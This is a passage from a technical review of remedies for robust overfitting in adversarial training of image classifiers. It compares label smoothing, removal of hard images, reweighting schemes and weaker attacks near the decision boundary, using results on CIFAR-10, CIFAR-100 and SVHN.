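| Random labels | 82.31 | 49.32 | 45.67 |
| Removed | 85.99 | 52.36 | 48.81 |

Giving random labels to the hardest tenth of the training set lowered robust accuracy under A³ by only 0.4 points, so the correct labels of these images add little to robustness. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the labels of easy images instead, robust accuracy declined throughout training. Randomizing the labels of the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, which again suggests that most of the original labels are right, since replacing largely wrong labels would have changed little.

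Early stopping provides some of the same benefit as removing hard images. Removing the hardest 10% gains 2.7 points under A³ after 200 epochs, but only 0.8 points on a shorter schedule that ends ten epochs after the learning rate first drops. Most of the harm from hard images therefore seems to come from training on them for too long.

### Softer labels

Since no single cutoff suits every budget, Lee and colleagues propose keeping all the images and softening their labels. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the target for the true class from 1 to, say, 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. Difficulty proportional label smoothing, or DPLS, sets a separate target for each image:

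$$q_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

The difficulty s<sub>i</sub> runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. On CIFAR-10, where λ = 0.5, the hardest image has a target of 0.5 for its true class, and an image of medium difficulty has a target of 0.75. The average target is about 0.9.

As in ABSLD, the pull on the true logit is q − p. For the hardest image, it is 0.1 when p is 0.4, compared with 0.6 under a hard label. When p reaches 0.6, the pull is −0.1, so training lowers the network's confidence. DPLS therefore lets the network learn hard images but stops it from becoming highly confident in them. A smaller weight cannot do this, because it only slows the rise in confidence and never reverses it.

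The next table compares the remedies for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under A³. "Uniform smoothing" gives every image a target of 0.9.

| Budget | No remedy (%) | Hardest 10% removed (%) | Uniform smoothing (%) | DPLS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.04 | 82.70 | 83.13 | 84.51 |
| 4/255 | 71.96 | 72.64 | 71.55 | 74.01 |
| 8/255 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |

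DPLS gains 1.5 to 2.2 points, and at 8/255 clean accuracy stays almost the same, at 87.13%. Uniform smoothing with the same average target has almost no effect, so the gain depends on which images get the soft labels. At 2/255, removing hard images slightly lowers robust accuracy, which fits the theory that they become a problem only under stronger attacks.

DPLS also adds 1.1 points to TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the gain is 23.7 points under PGD but 6.8 under A³, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the PGD result resembles gradient masking. DPLS even adds a point to MART, which gives extra weight to some of the same images. The ranking can also use a difficulty score from networks trained without attacks, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.8% to 52.9%.

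Combining two other remedies for robust overfitting, knowledge distillation and averaging the network's parameters, makes a network nearly as robust as DPLS does. In a comparison over 200 epochs, Lee and colleagues report robust accuracy under A³ of 53.5% for the combination and 54.0% for DPLS. The combination had higher clean accuracy (88.3% against 86.2%). Adding parameter averaging to DPLS raised its robust accuracy to 55.9%.

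### Smaller weights for hard images

Liu and colleagues tried the reverse of margin-based weighting and evaluated it with AutoAttack. They weighted each image by the probability the network gives its true class under attack, so images the network gets badly wrong receive little weight. In one experiment, they used a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. In the other, they fine-tuned a robust network on extra data for five epochs.

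| Setting | Equal weights (%) | Smaller weights for hard images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast training, CIFAR-10 | 44.48 | 46.15 |
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | 55.49 | 56.41 |
| Fine-tuning, SVHN | 72.18 | 72.72 |

The smaller weights did better in all three comparisons. This is consistent with most of the comparisons in earlier sections, where larger weights for low-margin images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

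Yet these weights still emphasize images near the boundary. If an attacked image is weighted by p, the probability the model gives its true class, and the weight is treated as a constant during the update, the gradient on the true logit has size p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95, so an image that the attack brings just to the boundary has about five times the gradient of one far away on either side. Liu and colleagues designed the scheme to play down hard images, but it comes closer to concentrating on the boundary than GAIRAT or MAIL does.

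Label noise may explain some of the gain in fine-tuning. According to the first version of the study by Liu and colleagues, a classifier labeled the 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, and some of those labels are bound to be wrong. The extra images for SVHN came from the data set itself, and the gain there was smaller.

In the fast-training experiment, too, changing the labels raised robust accuracy more than changing the weights did. Liu and colleagues also replaced most of each label with a running average of the network's predictions for that image. Robust accuracy rose by 6.7 points to 51.17%, compared with a gain of 1.7 points from changing the weights.

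They argue that successful remedies for robust overfitting all avoid fitting hard images in some way. In IAAT, they found that harder images tended to have smaller attack radii (a correlation of 0.88). Self-adaptive training blends labels with predictions and weights each image by the confidence of its blended label. There, the weights averaged about 0.4 for the hardest tenth of images and were close to 1 for the easiest tenth.

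### Weaker attacks near the boundary

Unlike these experiments, *Robust Alignment* isolates images that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin, and its result differs from both accounts of overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 100 epochs, leaving misclassified images unperturbed as MMA does. They defined near-boundary images as correctly classified images that an attack of 0.8/255 can cause the network to misclassify, and cut the training perturbation for these from 8/255 to either 0.8/255 or zero. In separate runs, they made the same cuts for the other correctly classified images.

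Weakening the attack on images near the decision boundary hardly changed the network's robustness, while weakening it on the other images severely reduced robustness. Using an attack of 0.8/255 on the near-boundary images also improved clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on near-boundary images add no patterns that the network can use on new images and only make its decision boundary more complex.

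A simpler explanation may be the size of the group. The band they chose is a tenth as wide as the budget, so it probably contains far fewer images than the rest of the training set. Changing the attack on a small group would have little effect whichever images were in it. The natural control would be to weaken the attack on an equally large random group of correctly classified images.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that changing the weights of certain near-boundary images matters little for robustness, but their experiment varied only the perturbations. Weakening the attack on an image does reduce its influence on training, but raising its weight while keeping the perturbation at full strength, as GAIRAT does, is a different treatment.

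Their full method, RAAT, combines weaker attacks on images near the boundary with a new penalty. To compute the penalty, RAAT attacks two randomly altered copies of an image and blends the results. It then penalizes differences between the prediction for this blend and the blend of the predictions for the unattacked copies. On a ResNet-18, RAAT raises clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. An earlier method that also encourages consistent predictions on altered copies, but does not treat near-boundary images differently, reaches 83.4% and 47.7%. RAAT's lead over this method is about the size of the variation between runs, so little of its gain can be confidently attributed to the weaker attacks.

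### Do the findings contradict each other?

The sharpest apparent conflict is between the MART paper's results and those of Lee and colleagues. In the MART paper, leaving misclassified training images unperturbed sharply reduced robust accuracy under PGD-20, whereas Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy under A³ rose when they removed the hardest 10% or 20% of images. The two groups of images must overlap heavily, since an adversarially trained network gets both wrong.

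However, the MART study kept the clean images in the training set, where the network could still learn features from them that an attacker can exploit, whereas Lee and colleagues removed them. Hard images may harm robustness most when the network trains only on their clean versions, less when it trains on their attacked versions, and least when they are left out. No study has compared all three treatments on the same images and under the same attack. If this ordering is right, MMA and IAAT lose some robustness by training on misclassified images without perturbing them.

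Much of the remaining conflict disappears once misclassified images are considered separately from images near the boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL give their largest weights to misclassified images, and Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues show that fitting such images for long does damage. These results are therefore good evidence against GAIRAT and MAIL as they stand, but weaker evidence against favouring images near the boundary. Wang and Liu's finding has the same limit because it also concerns misclassified images.

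Wrong labels only partly explain why hard examples can harm training. Some of the hardest images are mislabelled, and no weighting scheme should favour those. But the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 can train an ordinary classifier to 77.6% accuracy, so most of its labels are sound. A correct label can also become doubtful under attack. Wang and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with the argument that if an image lies close to another class, full confidence in its label may be unjustified for everything within 8/255 of it. That would explain why softer labels work better than removing hard examples, and it makes even correctly labelled images near the boundary a source of label noise.

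The remaining disagreement is whether correctly labelled images that lie close to another class should get more weight, as GAIRAT's designers believe, or a weaker attack, as *Robust Alignment* recommends. An experiment to settle this would need to take the hardest 10,000 images, set aside those that people find ambiguous or mislabelled, group the rest by estimated distance to the decision boundary, and change the weight of one group at a time. It would also need to measure robustness with AutoAttack and compare each group with a random group of the same size.
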